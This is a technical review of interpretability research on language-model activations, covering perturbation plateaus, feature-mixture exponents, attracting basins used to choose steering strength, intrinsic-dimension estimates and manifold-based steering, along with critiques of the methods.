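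Along pairs of true features that were off, the exponent was between 3 and 3.4, and was highest in the most crowded network. It fell towards 2 as the researchers tilted the directions away from the features. At a cosine of about 0.8 with the true features, it was 2.3 to 2.6, the same range as for the contrastive directions in language models. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim infer that the true exponent in language models may be considerably higher than 2.3. That is possible, but the match could be a coincidence, and they put little weight on the toy network's exact values.

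The check shows that the method detects feature-specific thresholds when the network is designed to have them. In the network with 8,192 features, two features each broke the plateau at a distance of 4.1 to 4.3, and their equal mixture broke it at 4.70, which implies an exponent of about 3. If the same formula held for all 8,192 features together, a random direction would break the plateau only at about 15, but a typical one broke it at 5.93. So the exponent describes mixtures of two features reasonably well, but one can't use it to calculate how a model treats noise spread over thousands of features, which is the noise that error correction has to remove.

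### SAE latents in the two tests

SAE latents looked like random directions in the March test but looked privileged in June. The results are compatible because the March test compares how soon the plateau ends along different directions, while the June exponent compares each pair of directions only with mixtures of that pair.

Suppose SAE latents and random directions all break the plateau at 40 degrees, so the March test would show no difference between them. With an exponent of 2.28, an equal mixture of two latents would break it at about 42 degrees, while a mixture of two random directions would still break it at 40. The model would then be slightly more sensitive to single latents than to mixtures of latents, but no more sensitive to single latents than to random directions.

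The researchers also chose the latents differently. In March, they used latents that were active on a particular prompt, and in June they used the 33 out of 16,000 latents that were most active over a large sample. The most active latents may have unusually good directions, since the SAE was trained on many examples of them. Measuring the angle and the exponent for a random sample of latents would show how much of the difference comes from the selection.

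### When downstream effects cancel

In the fit, any exponent above 2 counts as a departure from a quadratic response. But a quadratic response gives exactly $p = 2$ only if the two directions have perpendicular effects on later layers, and making the directions perpendicular at layer 2 doesn't ensure that their effects are perpendicular at layer 40.

Let $c$ be the cosine between the two effects. For two equally sensitive directions, a quadratic response then puts the equal mixture at

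$$\sin\alpha = \frac{\sin\alpha_1}{\sqrt{1+c}}$$

With $c = -0.11$, the effects cancel slightly. If two directions each break the plateau at 20 degrees, their mixture breaks it at 21.2 degrees, the same angle as for a superellipse with $p = 2.4$. The full curves also differ by about 1% at most, so the quality of the fits doesn't distinguish them.

The random baselines don't rule out the possibility that the effects of contrastive directions tend to cancel. A random direction and its opposite are equally likely to be chosen, so the effects of two random directions will cancel in some pairs and reinforce each other in others, and the typical exponent stays near 2. Contrastive directions have a fixed sign, such as from English to French, so their effects could in principle cancel more often than not. There is no obvious reason why they should, and since the language directions all start from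 English, one might even expect their effects to reinforce each other.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim mix the two directions over 90 degrees, so they combine the first direction with the second but not with the reverse of the second. Reversing one direction would change the sign of $c$. If cancellation explained an exponent of 2.4, the reversed pair would have an exponent of about 1.7. If the model has separate thresholds for the two concepts in both their original and reversed directions, both exponents would be above 2. Measuring the reversed pair would distinguish these explanations and needs no new data.

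### Robustness, manifolds and superposition

One of two other explanations that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim discuss is that plateaus reflect robustness the model learned for some other reason, perhaps broad basins of attraction, and have nothing to do with error correction. They reply that the exponents would still differ between candidate features and baselines, whatever causes the plateaus. General robustness does not explain that difference, and neither do Lawrence Chan's two assumptions about the first plateau experiments, that the model behaves correctly on real text and that read-off is linear. Those assumptions account for sensitivity to concepts such as gender, but they don't explain why a mixture of two concepts is less effective than either concept alone, which requires something nonlinear.

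The other explanation is that natural activations lie on a curved manifold, and that later layers move activations back onto it when they are slightly off. A contrastive direction might then lead to another part of the manifold, while a mixture might lead off it. If so, the effect of mixing should depend on whether the concepts go together in ordinary text. Poor women are often mentioned in text, yet the wealth and gender pair had an exponent of 2.40, about the average. One pair is not enough to settle the question, but the researchers have exponents for 318 pairs and could sort them by how often the two concepts occur together.

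The inference from the exponents to superposition is the least secure step. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim present the result as the first evidence outside toy models for feature-specific error correction, and in turn for computation in superposition. But the earlier example network with 768 perpendicular features would also have an exponent above 2, without any superposition. Superposition also requires the model to privilege more directions than it has dimensions, and the preprint tests 33 contrastive directions in models with thousands of dimensions.

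### High exponents without features

Measuring $p$ requires no labelled data, so the researchers hoped to find features by searching for the directions with the highest exponents. In 2024, Stefan Heimersheim had suggested a similar search for peaks in sensitivity. The researchers' early attempts found directions with high exponents that didn't otherwise behave like features. They now think a high exponent is necessary for a feature but not sufficient, and haven't published the details.

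Their own formula suggests a reason. Suppose four perpendicular features each break the plateau at 20 degrees, with $p = 3$. An equal mixture of the first two breaks it at 22.6 degrees, as does an equal mixture of the other two. Mixing these two bundles equally raises the angle to 25.5 degrees. The sine of the angle grows by the same factor at both steps, so the fitted exponent is again 3. More generally, the exponent is the same for bundles of features as for single features, as long as the two bundles have no features in common. A contrastive direction for "Haskell" could therefore combine features for indentation, type signatures and arrows and still score well.

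Sensitive directions can also be redundant. The MELBO-based post *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors* (2024) reports hundreds of mutually perpendicular vectors that all steer a model towards similar behaviour. If each counted as a feature, the model would have hundreds of features for writing code.

The J-lens, a method from Anthropic, assigns a direction to each token in the vocabulary. According to *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, it applies the Jacobian, the final normalization and the unembedding to an activation. *Francisco Ferreira da Silva's Shortform* reports a later test that measured exponents for J-lens directions in Qwen3.6-27B, a model three times the size of the largest in the preprint. The test used 100 pairs of directions for Chinese words and perturbed the stream at layer 36 of 64. The model showed no sign of privileging the J-lens directions,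 although it did privilege contrastive ones. The researchers found this result hard to interpret.

Either the J-lens directions aren't features or the exponent misses some features, in which case a high exponent isn't even necessary for a direction to be a feature. Ferreira da Silva responded by lowering his confidence in both methods. Researchers could test the exponent on its own in the toy network, where the features are known. They could search for the directions with the highest exponents and count how many are single features, how many are bundles and how many are neither.

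## Attracting basins and what steering does to them

In March 2026, researchers rotated Qwen 3's activations from English towards Mandarin, and the text began to change at about the angle where the plateau ended. Beyond that angle, the activation might have entered a second stable region or a part of the space where every further step changes the output.

In October 2026, Finlayson and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire and several universities published a preprint that examines both sides of such boundaries. They suspect that a model's layers funnel activations towards regions that produce coherent text. If so, steering would work by moving an activation from one region to another. They call the work largely exploratory, and nobody outside the team seems to have published a replication yet.

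### A circle through the layers

Their probe starts from an activation $x$ and a direction $u$ of length one at right angles to it. With $\hat x$ for $x$ scaled to length one, they follow the circle

$$\gamma(\theta) = \|x\|_2\,(u\sin\theta + \hat x\cos\theta)$$

This is a rotation at constant length that goes all the way round. It starts at $x$, points along $u$ at 90 degrees, reaches $-x$ at 180 degrees and then returns. They send the circle through a block $f$ of one or more layers, which turns it into another closed curve, $\eta(\theta) = f(\gamma(\theta))$, and take two measurements at every angle:

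$$\text{norm growth} = \frac{\|\eta(\theta)\|_2}{\|\gamma(\theta)\|_2}, \qquad \text{speed} = \|\dot\eta(\theta)\|_2$$

Norm growth is the factor by which the layers lengthen the vector. Speed is how fast the output moves as the angle changes. The input moves at a constant rate, so any variation in speed comes from the layers. A dip in speed therefore marks an attracting basin, where neighbouring points end up closest together.

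If the block only multiplied its input by a matrix, it would turn the circle into an ellipse. The speed would have two equal dips on opposite sides of the circle, with two equal peaks halfway between them. Two dips 60 degrees apart would therefore require a nonlinearity.

The researchers took natural activations from random positions in FineWeb and another large text collection, The Pile, and tested Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. They compared the natural activations with three kinds of synthetic ones:

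- Norm-matched activations point in random directions. Their lengths come from a normal distribution with the mean and variance of the natural lengths.
- Shuffled activations take each coordinate from a different natural activation. Every coordinate keeps its usual range of values, but the correlations between coordinates disappear.
- Gaussian activations come from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of natural activations, like the random starting points that Heimersheim used in GPT-2.

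### Norm growth around natural activations

When $u$ is chosen at random, the norm-growth curves have a similar shape in all three models, except in the early and late layers of some models. A layer lengthens the vector modestly near a natural activation and by a larger amount farther around the circle. In several layers, the curve also has a small peak at the natural activation, in the middle of this region of low growth.

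The low zone isn't specific to real text, because shuffled and Gaussian activations also lie in it. Norm-matched activations lie outside it, but they are also the only synthetic activations that lack the natural mean, so the zone may reflect little more than that mean. For example, suppose every natural activation is 10 units long, with a component of 9 units along a common direction that the layer ignores. The layer then responds only to the rest of the vector, which is 4.4 units long. A random vector 10 units long lies almost entirely in directions the layer responds to, so the layer receives more than twice the signal and probably adds a longer vector.

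The small peak does set natural activations apart. Gaussian and shuffled activations lack it, or have only a very small one in Qwen. At many layers, they even get shorter. A layer that adds a vector $r$ to the activation $x$ shortens it only if

$$\cos(x, r) < -\frac{\|r\|_2}{2\|x\|_2}$$

If $r$ is 30% as long as $x$, the cosine between them must be below −0.15, which is practically impossible for two random vectors in 4,096 dimensions. The layer's output must therefore systematically point partly opposite to these activations. Natural activations, by contrast, generally grow longer.

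Length could account for part of the difference in norm growth. Each block normalizes its input, so the vector it adds depends mainly on the activation's direction, and the same addition changes a long activation by a smaller percentage. Gaussian activations have the same average squared length as natural ones, but their lengths can have a different distribution. If a few natural activations are very long, most of the others could be shorter than a typical Gaussian one and grow more for that reason alone. Rescaling the Gaussian activations to match the natural distribution of lengths would remove this difference. But length can't fully explain the shrinkage, because an activation of any length shrinks only if the layer adds a vector that points partly in the opposite direction.

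### Telling natural from synthetic

Finlayson and colleagues use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well norm growth separates natural activations from synthetic ones. The curve describes a classifier that labels an activation natural whenever its norm growth exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold correctly labels more of the natural activations but also mislabels more of the synthetic ones. The curve plots the share of natural activations labeled correctly against the share of synthetic ones mislabeled, and the area under it summarizes the classifier's performance across all thresholds.

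The area also equals the probability that a randomly chosen natural activation scores higher than a randomly chosen synthetic one. Suppose three natural activations have norm growths of 1.03, 1.06 and 1.09, and three synthetic ones have 0.96, 0.99 and 1.04. The natural activation has the higher value in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. A random score gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect one gives 1.

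The table shows the results for norm growth, and for a second test that uses the speed between pairs of activations.

| Model | Norm growth, Gaussian, best layer | Norm growth, Gaussian, last layer listed | Speed barrier, Gaussian pairs | Speed barrier, shuffled pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.983 | 0.555 | 0.963 | 0.980 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.997 | 0.742 | 0.984 | 0.996 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.965 | 0.478 | 0.938 | 0.986 |

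At the best layers, norm growth separates natural from Gaussian activations very well. Picking the best of 13 to 15 layers inflates the result, but luck can't explain values this high, because with 128 activations of each kind, an uninformative score would usually fall within about 0.07 of 0.5. But the separation depends heavily on depth. In Qwen it falls to 0.690 at layer 16 before reaching its maximum at layer 26, and near the end of Llama and Qwen it is little or no better than chance.

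The AUROC depends only on how the values rank. If every natural activation grew by 5.1% and every synthetic one by 5.0%, the score would still be 1. A high AUROC therefore shows that the layers consistently affect the two groups differently, but the difference may be too small to matter for the output.

### Synthetic activations that drift

Finlayson and colleagues also inserted synthetic activations at various layers and followed them through the rest of the network. The norm growth of the synthetic activations gradually approached that of natural ones. Norm-matched activations grew very fast at first, then slowly, then at close to the natural rate. The researchers drew new circles around the activations in Llama at layers 13 to 28. The norm-matched activation entered the zone of low growth almost at once, and the shuffled one eventually reached a small peak like those of natural activations.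 The researchers interpret this as error correction spread over many layers.

Dilution is a simpler explanation. Every layer adds its own output to the stream, so the inserted vector makes up less and less of it. If the additions are perpendicular to the inserted vector and double the total length, that vector accounts for a quarter of the squared length. The stream then consists mostly of the layers' outputs and may look natural even if no layer has removed any of the inserted vector. The shrinking at individual layers is better evidence of removal, because a layer can shorten the stream only by cancelling part of it.

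A synthetic activation also has no correct state to return to, so it could just be moving towards the average activation. Fernando and Guitchounts faced the same ambiguity when they displaced activations in Llama. One could resolve it here by adding noise to a natural activation and checking whether the noisy activation ends up closer to its own undisturbed path than to the paths of other texts.

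None of these measurements was of the text the model would write. Mack and Turner found that steering vectors with too large a norm made a model write gibberish, so the broader hypothesis that the layers practically guarantee a coherent continuation from almost any activation seems too strong.

### Barriers between pairs of activations

On a circle through a single natural activation $x$, the speed dips at $x$ and peaks about 90 degrees away on either side. A matrix could produce this dip, but not together with the norm-growth curve, so the two curves together are evidence of a nonlinearity. If the block multiplied its input by a matrix $A$, the speed at $x$ would be $\|x\|_2\|Au\|_2$, where $u$ is the unit vector perpendicular to $x$ in the plane of the circle. This is also the length of the output at 90 degrees, so a low speed at $x$ would require low norm growth at 90 degrees, but the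 models show high growth at that angle. However, synthetic activations have much the same dip when the block is a single layer.

The difference appears when the circle passes through two activations and the block contains several layers, such as layers 16 to 19 of Llama. Two natural activations then each have their own dip, with a barrier of high speed between them, while two shuffled or Gaussian activations generally share one wide dip. Finlayson and colleagues took 128 new pairs of natural activations, found the lowest speed near each activation, and measured the height of the barrier in between, setting it to zero if the two activations shared a dip. This height separates natural from synthetic pairs with an AUROC of 0.938 to 0.996.

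We should expect no barrier between Gaussian activations. If $a$ and $b$ are independent samples from a normal distribution with mean zero, then $a\cos\theta + b\sin\theta$ has the same distribution for any angle $\theta$. Every point on the path is then as typical as its ends, so the average speed would not peak in the middle in any network. Activations have a nonzero mean, which brings the middle of the path closer to the mean, but the path still passes through ordinary samples. A path between two natural activations, by contrast, passes through blends that text probably never produces.

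The test, like Heimersheim's comparison of starting points in GPT-2, therefore shows that the layers respond to structure beyond the activations' mean and covariance. Neither experiment shows that this structure exists to correct errors. A stricter comparison would use synthetic activations that copy more of the natural structure, such as activations built from SAE latents. Those activations lacked plateaus in GPT-2.

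Speed also mixes two effects. If $r$ is the length of the output and $n$ is its direction, then

$$\|\dot\eta\|_2^2 = \dot r^2 + r^2\,\|\dot n\|_2^2$$

If the output turns equally fast everywhere, but the norm growth is 1.1 at an activation and 1.5 at the barrier, the speed is at least 36% higher at the barrier, even though the layers separate directions no more there than elsewhere. The next block normalizes its input, which discards this difference in length. Dividing the speed by the output's length would show how much of each barrier comes from turning.

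Even with that correction, a dip would show only that distances are compressed relative to the barrier, which is not enough to establish an attractor. For example, if four layers triple distances at the barrier and increase them by 20% in the dip, two activations in the same basin still end up farther apart than they started.

To look at more than two activations at once, Finlayson and colleagues replaced the circle with a sphere through three natural activations in OLMo and measured how much layers 16 to 21 stretched each small patch of it. In six such maps, the areas of low stretch lie close together in one hemisphere. This follows partly from the construction, because any three points on a sphere fit in one hemisphere. They also suggest that all natural activations lie within one cluster of basins, but establishing this would take many more samples.

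### Refusing a harmless question

The first steering experiment concerns refusal in Llama 3 8B Instruct, a version of Llama trained to follow instructions. Finlayson and colleagues computed a refusal direction by contrasting the activations for harmful and harmless requests at the token that ends the user's message. They then mapped the stretching around each token of the model's reply, with the refusal direction on one axis and a random direction on the other.

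When the model answered "Why is the sky blue?", its activations lay in basins of low stretch, and many maps had a second, shallower basin in the direction of refusal. When it refused to answer "How do I poison someone?", its activations lay in a deep basin on the refusal side, often with a shallow one on the compliance side.

The researchers then asked about the sky again and moved only the first token of the reply to the point of lowest speed in the refusal basin. The model refused to answer, and most of the later, unsteered tokens also fell into refusal basins.

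The later tokens add little evidence for the basins. Once a reply opens with a refusal, the words that follow continue it, so we would expect their activations to resemble those of other refusals. Forcing the first word in any other way would probably have the same effect.

The first token is more interesting, but this is one case, and there is no comparison in which the activation stops just short of the barrier. The model might have refused only because the push was strong. Researchers usually steer towards refusal with a weaker push at every token of the request and the reply. Gradually raising the strength on each of many harmless questions would show whether refusals begin where the activation crosses the barrier.

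### Basins for English, Chinese and Greek

Language is easier to measure because a single token's script often reveals it. The researchers averaged Llama's activations at layer 16 over Wikipedia articles in English, Chinese and Greek, and subtracted the averages to get steering vectors between the languages. They drew spheres through activations from each language, using the directions from English to Chinese and from English to Greek, and measured the stretching over layers 16 to 19.

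All six maps, two for each language, show three basins, and each activation lies in the basin for its own language. The English basin is the largest, and the Chinese and Greek basins fill the rest of the space. Finlayson and colleagues take this as a hint that Llama, whose training text was mostly English, organizes languages in a hierarchy with English at the top.

Starting both vectors from English doesn't explain why its basin is larger, because the vectors from Chinese to English and from Chinese to Greek span the same plane and would give the same sphere. But each sphere is a thin slice through 4,096 dimensions, and a basin's size in that slice may not match its size in the whole space.

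The researchers also rotated English and Chinese activations along the direction between the two languages and recorded the most likely next token at each angle. Activations in one basin produced English tokens, and those in the other produced Chinese tokens. At least in Llama, then, there is a second region beyond the boundary where the output language is stable. The rotations in Qwen 3 had not settled whether such a region exists.

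They removed the context for this measurement. Removing it had made little difference to norm growth, but the output language may depend more on context. In ordinary English text, attention keeps bringing in information from earlier English words, which could push the boundary farther away or pull a steered activation back across it. The basin positions measured without context are therefore only a rough guide to how far one has to steer in running text.

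### Choosing a steering strength

The strongest test of the basins' role is whether they can be used to improve steering. Adding a vector of fixed length might move one activation into the Chinese basin, leave a second short of the barrier and move a third too far. If so, choosing the length separately for each activation should make steering more effective.

The method of Finlayson and colleagues first finds the speed basin that contains the original activation. It then searches along the steering direction for the deepest dip, up to a maximum strength, and adds just enough of the steering vector to move the activation there. If the only other dip lies in the opposite direction, which often happens when the model is already writing Chinese, the method doesn't steer at all. If there is no other dip in either direction, which happened in less than 0.5% of cases, it uses a fixed strength. The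 researchers call the method parameter-free, though it still needs the maximum strength and the fixed fallback strength.

They compared it with the plain difference between the two language averages, with the same vector at a strength tuned on 1,000 English activations, and with an "oracle" that picks the best strength for each activation by looking at the output. They tested every method on 10,000 tokens from English Wikipedia and 10,000 from other web text. The table gives the percentage of steered activations whose most likely next token was non-Chinese or Chinese. In the remaining cases, that token belonged to no particular language, as with punctuation.

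| Strength | Non-Chinese, Wikipedia | Non-Chinese, other web text | Chinese, Wikipedia | Chinese, other web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 17.16 | 18.74 | 59.23 | 58.61 |
| Tuned, fixed | 11.18 | 8.18 | 68.07 | 74.81 |
| Chosen by basin | 10.55 | 6.61 | 69.10 | 77.94 |
| Oracle | 4.43 | 3.92 | 79.13 | 82.36 |

The preprint's headline result is a 19% relative reduction in non-Chinese tokens on web text other than Wikipedia, from 8.18% to 6.61% (1.57 percentage points). On Wikipedia, where the researchers had tuned the fixed strength, the share fell from 11.18% to 10.55% (0.63 points). Both differences are statistically significant. But tuning the fixed strength, a single number used for all activations, cut non-Chinese tokens on Wikipedia by much more, 6 percentage points.

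The gap between the tuned strength and the oracle measures how much a better choice of strength could improve the results. Using the basins to choose the strength closes 9% of this gap on Wikipedia and 37% on other web text. If the right strength were the one that reaches the bottom of the next basin, the method should come closer to the oracle. The speed measurements evidently contain some of the information needed to choose the right strength for each activation, but much of it is missing.

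### Why choosing by basin might help

The gain could arise just because the output is insensitive to small changes in the activation, without any pull towards the bottom of the basin. An activation in the middle of the second dip is well past the point where the output changes, whatever produces the two flat areas. The gain therefore doesn't show that contraction causes the improvement, or that basins are the only reason steering works.

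Differences in length could also explain some of the gain. A vector of length 10 at right angles to an activation of length 10 turns it by 45 degrees, but it turns an activation of length 20 by only 27 degrees. A fixed vector therefore has a weaker effect on long activations. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) deals with this by making the added vector a fixed fraction of each activation's own length:

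$$h' = h + \alpha\,\|h\|_2\,\hat v$$

Here $\hat v$ is the steering direction, scaled to length one. The basin method adjusts for activation length because it looks for dips at particular angles, but the fixed-strength baselines don't. A baseline that used this formula with one tuned value of $\alpha$ would show how much the basins add. The length adjustment might explain why the gain was larger on other web text, if activations there differ in length from those on Wikipedia.

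Strength can also vary between prompts without using basins. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) compares each prompt's activation with examples of desired and undesired behaviour, and steers less when the activation already resembles the desired ones. It also reduces the strength, sometimes to zero, when the prompt is unlike any of the examples. The basin method similarly leaves an activation unchanged if the other basin lies behind it. One could test whether the basin's exact position matters by shuffling the chosen strengths among the activations. If the results stayed the same, the basins would be useful only for finding a good overall range of strengths.

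Adding a vector also makes the activation longer, whereas moving it along the circle keeps its length fixed. If the vector is at right angles to the activation and the next basin is 45 degrees away, an activation steered to that basin is 41% longer than the point on the circle in the same direction, so later blocks turn it less. Aparin and Gaintseva found in seven models that activations represent concepts mainly by their direction, which supports searching along a circle. But they also found that a modest increase in length can help the model express a new concept without losing others, so a search along the circle may miss part of steering's effect.

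The test covers one pair of languages in one model and measures only the script of the next token, not whether the Chinese token makes sense or whether the model would go on writing in Chinese. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) gives a reason to be careful about extending such results. In multiple-choice tests, the geometry of an individual activation predicted whether steering would succeed on that question, but this relationship did not hold when the model wrote freely. The paper suggests that multiple-choice questions make the relationship look simpler than it is, because they have few possible answers, depend on one token and give the model no time to drift. The language test has more possible answers but also depends on one token. Steering whole passages and rating both their language and coherence would show whether the advantage lasts.

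## Manifolds, dimension and geometry that persists across layers and models

The barriers between basins could arise if natural activations lie on a thin, curved manifold and later layers move slightly displaced activations back onto it. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim suggested this as an alternative explanation to error correction along feature directions but didn't test it.

### Counting dimensions from nearest neighbours

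A manifold is a set that looks flat at close range. A circle is a one-dimensional manifold because any short piece of it is almost a straight line, and the surface of a sphere is a two-dimensional one. A manifold's intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it. This can be smaller than the number of directions in which the data vary. For example, points on a circle vary equally in two directions, but one angle is enough to locate each one.

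A normal distribution with the same mean and covariance doesn't preserve this structure. For example, if the original points lie on a circle of radius 1, only about 15% of random vectors from the matching normal distribution land within 0.1 of the circle. The manifold account could explain why the covariance-matched starting points in GPT-2 had no plateau. They may lie too far from the natural activations for later layers to return them consistently.

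A common estimator, TwoNN, uses the distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ from each activation to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. If the points are spread evenly over a small $d$-dimensional patch, the probability that $r_2/r_1$ exceeds $m$ is $m^{-d}$. The second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first for half of the points on a line and a quarter of those on a plane, but for only about one in a million in 20 dimensions. In high dimensions, the two distances are therefore nearly equal. The maximum-likelihood estimate from $N$ points is

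$$\hat d = \left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln\frac{r_{i,2}}{r_{i,1}}\right]^{-1}$$

*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the formula for any number of neighbours and uses 20. Here is the calculation with two neighbours, for five activations from a larger sample.

| Activation | $r_1$ | $r_2$ | $r_2/r_1$ | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.10 | 0.095 |
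| 2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 0.223 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.40 | 0.336 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.80 | 0.588 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 3.00 | 1.099 |

The logarithms average 0.468, so the estimated dimension is 1/0.468, or about 2.1.

Using more neighbours reduces the random error, but the added neighbours lie farther away, where the manifold may have curved. Very short distances can also give misleading results, because activations may scatter slightly around the manifold in every direction and so fill the whole space at that scale.

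### About twenty dimensions out of hundreds

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim cite a 2023 paper by Cheng, Kervadec and Baroni for the idea that activations lie on a low-dimensional manifold. That paper is about geometric and information-theoretic compression in language models. Also in 2023, Valeriani and colleagues reported that the intrinsic dimension peaks in the intermediate layers.

*Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) reproduced this peak with TwoNN, using the last-token activations of 50,000 hundred-word sequences. The intrinsic dimension peaked in the middle layers of every model, and again near the end in OLMo, Pythia and Qwen. It was always orders of magnitude smaller than the activation spaces, which had more than 3,500 dimensions. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the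 TwoNN estimate peaked at about 19 to 22 in six smaller models with 768 to 2,048 dimensions, or 1 to 3% of the available dimensions.

If natural activations in GPT-2 small lie on a 20-dimensional manifold, then 2.6% (20/768) of a random perturbation's squared length lies along the manifold. Layers that removed the rest of the perturbation would shrink its length about sixfold.

An activation rotated by 40 degrees can still be much closer to its starting point than to the activation of a different text. Near the start of GPT-2 small, activations are about 56 units long and 40 units apart. Rotating one by 40 degrees in a random direction moves it 38 units but leaves it about 52 units from a typical other activation, because the perturbation is nearly perpendicular to the line between them. Layers that moved it to the nearest natural activation would therefore usually restore the original. This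 makes the manifold account compatible with wide plateaus, though the layers would have to undo a large displacement.

The dimension also depends on which activations one includes, even for the same model. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) notes that this choice is less obvious for language models than for image models, where each image has one representation per layer. The last token is a natural choice because its activation can depend on all the tokens before it. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process* instead collects activations from successive tokens of answers to 50 maths problems, so its sample contains many activations from the same answer.

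A low estimate of dimension doesn't establish that the set is smooth, either. In 20 dimensions, halving the typical distance to the nearest neighbour takes about a million times as many samples. Even with a large collection of texts, we can therefore learn little about the set's shape at the scale of a small perturbation.

### Tokens that don't fit a manifold

*Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (2025) tests the hypothesis at individual tokens in models including Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B. It lists the tokens for which it rejects the hypothesis, including "Georgia", "reckless" and "Environmental". A set can fail to be a manifold if, for example, a line meets a surface, because the meeting point has no single dimension.

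One of the lists has 58 tokens with p-values up to 0.00078. In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, about 39 would have p-values that low by chance, unless the values are already corrected for the number of tests. The total number of rejections is therefore more informative than any single token.

These results concern the embedding matrix, which holds one fixed vector per token, whereas plateau experiments perturb activations after at least one layer. Context could smooth out the irregularities by then, but some may remain at layer 2, where experiments usually perturb, because an activation there probably still depends heavily on its token.

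The manifold account of plateaus could be right even if activations don't lie on a smooth manifold. Later layers could return activations to a set made of separate clumps, or of pieces with different dimensions, as long as the set is thin and most perturbations leave it. But researchers could then no longer assume that a short step in some direction stays on the set, which would make the account harder to test.

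### Separating the manifold from the features

If layers correct errors along features, the plateau should end early whenever a perturbation adds a feature, even if the resulting activation is unlike any produced by real text. If layers instead return activations to a manifold, the plateau should end early only when the perturbation leads towards another natural activation. These predictions differ in two of four cases.

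| Perturbation | Resembles real text? | Correction along features | Return to the manifold |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature | Yes | Early end | Early end |
| One feature | No | Early end | Late end |
| Mixture of features | Yes | Late end | Early end |
| Mixture of features | No | Late end | Late end |

An experiment could fill in this table by using written sentences to supply the natural destinations. Going from "The rich man sat down" to "The poor woman sat down" changes two concepts and ends at a real activation. Adding the same vector to an activation from a mathematical proof probably wouldn't produce a natural one. Pairs of sentences that differ only in wealth or only in gender would provide the single-feature cases. The researcher would then rotate every activation by the same angles and compare where the plateaus end. They would have to match the directions for how much activations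 normally vary along them, since that affects sensitivity on either account.

The exponents above 2 for contrastive directions slightly support the feature account, because many of those rotations started from unrelated text and probably produced unnatural activations. But nobody measured how far each rotation moved from natural activations, and single directions may have stayed closer to them than mixtures did.

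### Steering along a curve

Some steering methods already try to stay on the manifold. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the layer-28 activations for each correct answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. The curve formed a loop with the days of the week in order. The model's output probabilities formed a matching loop, because the probability not assigned to the correct day went mostly to the days next to it.

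They then replaced the activation with 50 successive points along either the curve or the straight line between two days. The most likely answer moved through the days in order along the curve, but jumped between days that aren't adjacent along the straight line.

Returning points to the manifold would produce such a jump. Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle, and later layers move every point on the straight line from Thursday to Sunday to the nearest point on that circle. The first tenth of the line would produce only 2% of the change in angle, while the middle fifth would produce more than half. The response curve would be fairly flat, then steep, then flat again, even though the response changes at a steady rate along the circle itself.

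But near the middle of the straight line, the model sometimes gave more probability to unrelated tokens than to any single day. If the later layers had fully returned the activation to the circle, the model would have produced a day. Llama has only four layers after layer 28, which may be too few to complete the correction. The midpoint between Thursday and Sunday would also be far from the circle, at a distance of 78% of its radius, compared with 10% for the midpoint between neighbouring days. Repeating the experiment at an early layer and comparing these two midpoints would show whether later layers can correct small departures but not large ones.

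Wurgaft and colleagues measured how natural the outputs were by computing the outputs' average distance from a curve fitted to the model's ordinary outputs. For steering between weekdays, the distance was 0.34 along curved paths and 0.93 along straight ones. For ages, it was 5.21 and 13.49. They also searched for activations that would produce a natural sequence of outputs. The paths they found followed the activation curve more closely than straight lines did, though the match was weaker for ages than for weekdays, months or letters.

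This is good evidence that the shape of the set matters to the model's output, at least for concepts with a known order that the model outputs as its next token. It is weaker evidence about plateaus, because the endpoints were averages and the researchers also averaged the outputs over 16 prompts. If each prompt's output jumped sharply at different points on the curve, the average would still change smoothly.

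*Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents a steering method for behaviours without a known order. It uses polynomial kernel PCA, which represents each activation by combinations of its coordinates, such as products of two or three of them, and keeps the directions with the most variation. A straight step in this new space corresponds to a curved path in the original activation space. After each step, the method converts the result back to an activation and restores the part that the new space left out.

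To justify the curved path, they trained autoencoders on activations and compared the length of the shortest route along the learned surface with the straight-line distance. The ratio of the first to the second was often well above 1, which they interpreted as curvature. However, they measured the route in activation space and the straight line in the autoencoder's coordinates. If the autoencoder doubled every length when converting its coordinates back to activations, even a flat surface would give a ratio of 2. A ratio above 1 can indicate curvature only if the two scales match.

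They tested steering on two models with fewer than 4 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions about traits such as power-seeking, the curved method changed the answers more than straight steering in seven of eight comparisons. For power-seeking in Llama 3.2 1B, it raised the probability of the matching answer by 47 percentage points, compared with 16 for straight steering. When the models wrote freely, the curved method was better in three comparisons, worse in four and equal in one. For rudeness in Llama, it raised the judge's score by 26 points out of 100, compared with 86 for straight steering.

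The curved method also varies its step length between activations, while the straight baseline uses a fixed length. Part of the gain on multiple-choice questions could therefore come from better step lengths. A straight baseline with the same step lengths would isolate the effect of the curve.

### Angle and length

A curved path can change both the direction and the length of an activation. Aparin and Gaintseva used linear classifiers to test which of the two carries information about a concept. For sentiment in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, classifiers trained on complete activations were right 92.5% of the time, compared with 92.4% for those trained on activations scaled to length one and 53.4% for those trained on lengths alone. The pattern was similar for truthfulness and toxicity, and in the other six models, which have up to 70 billion parameters.

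Lengths still vary between texts. Three quarters of the way through each model, their standard deviation was 6 to 9% of the mean in the Llama and Qwen models, but 53% in Gemma 2 9B.

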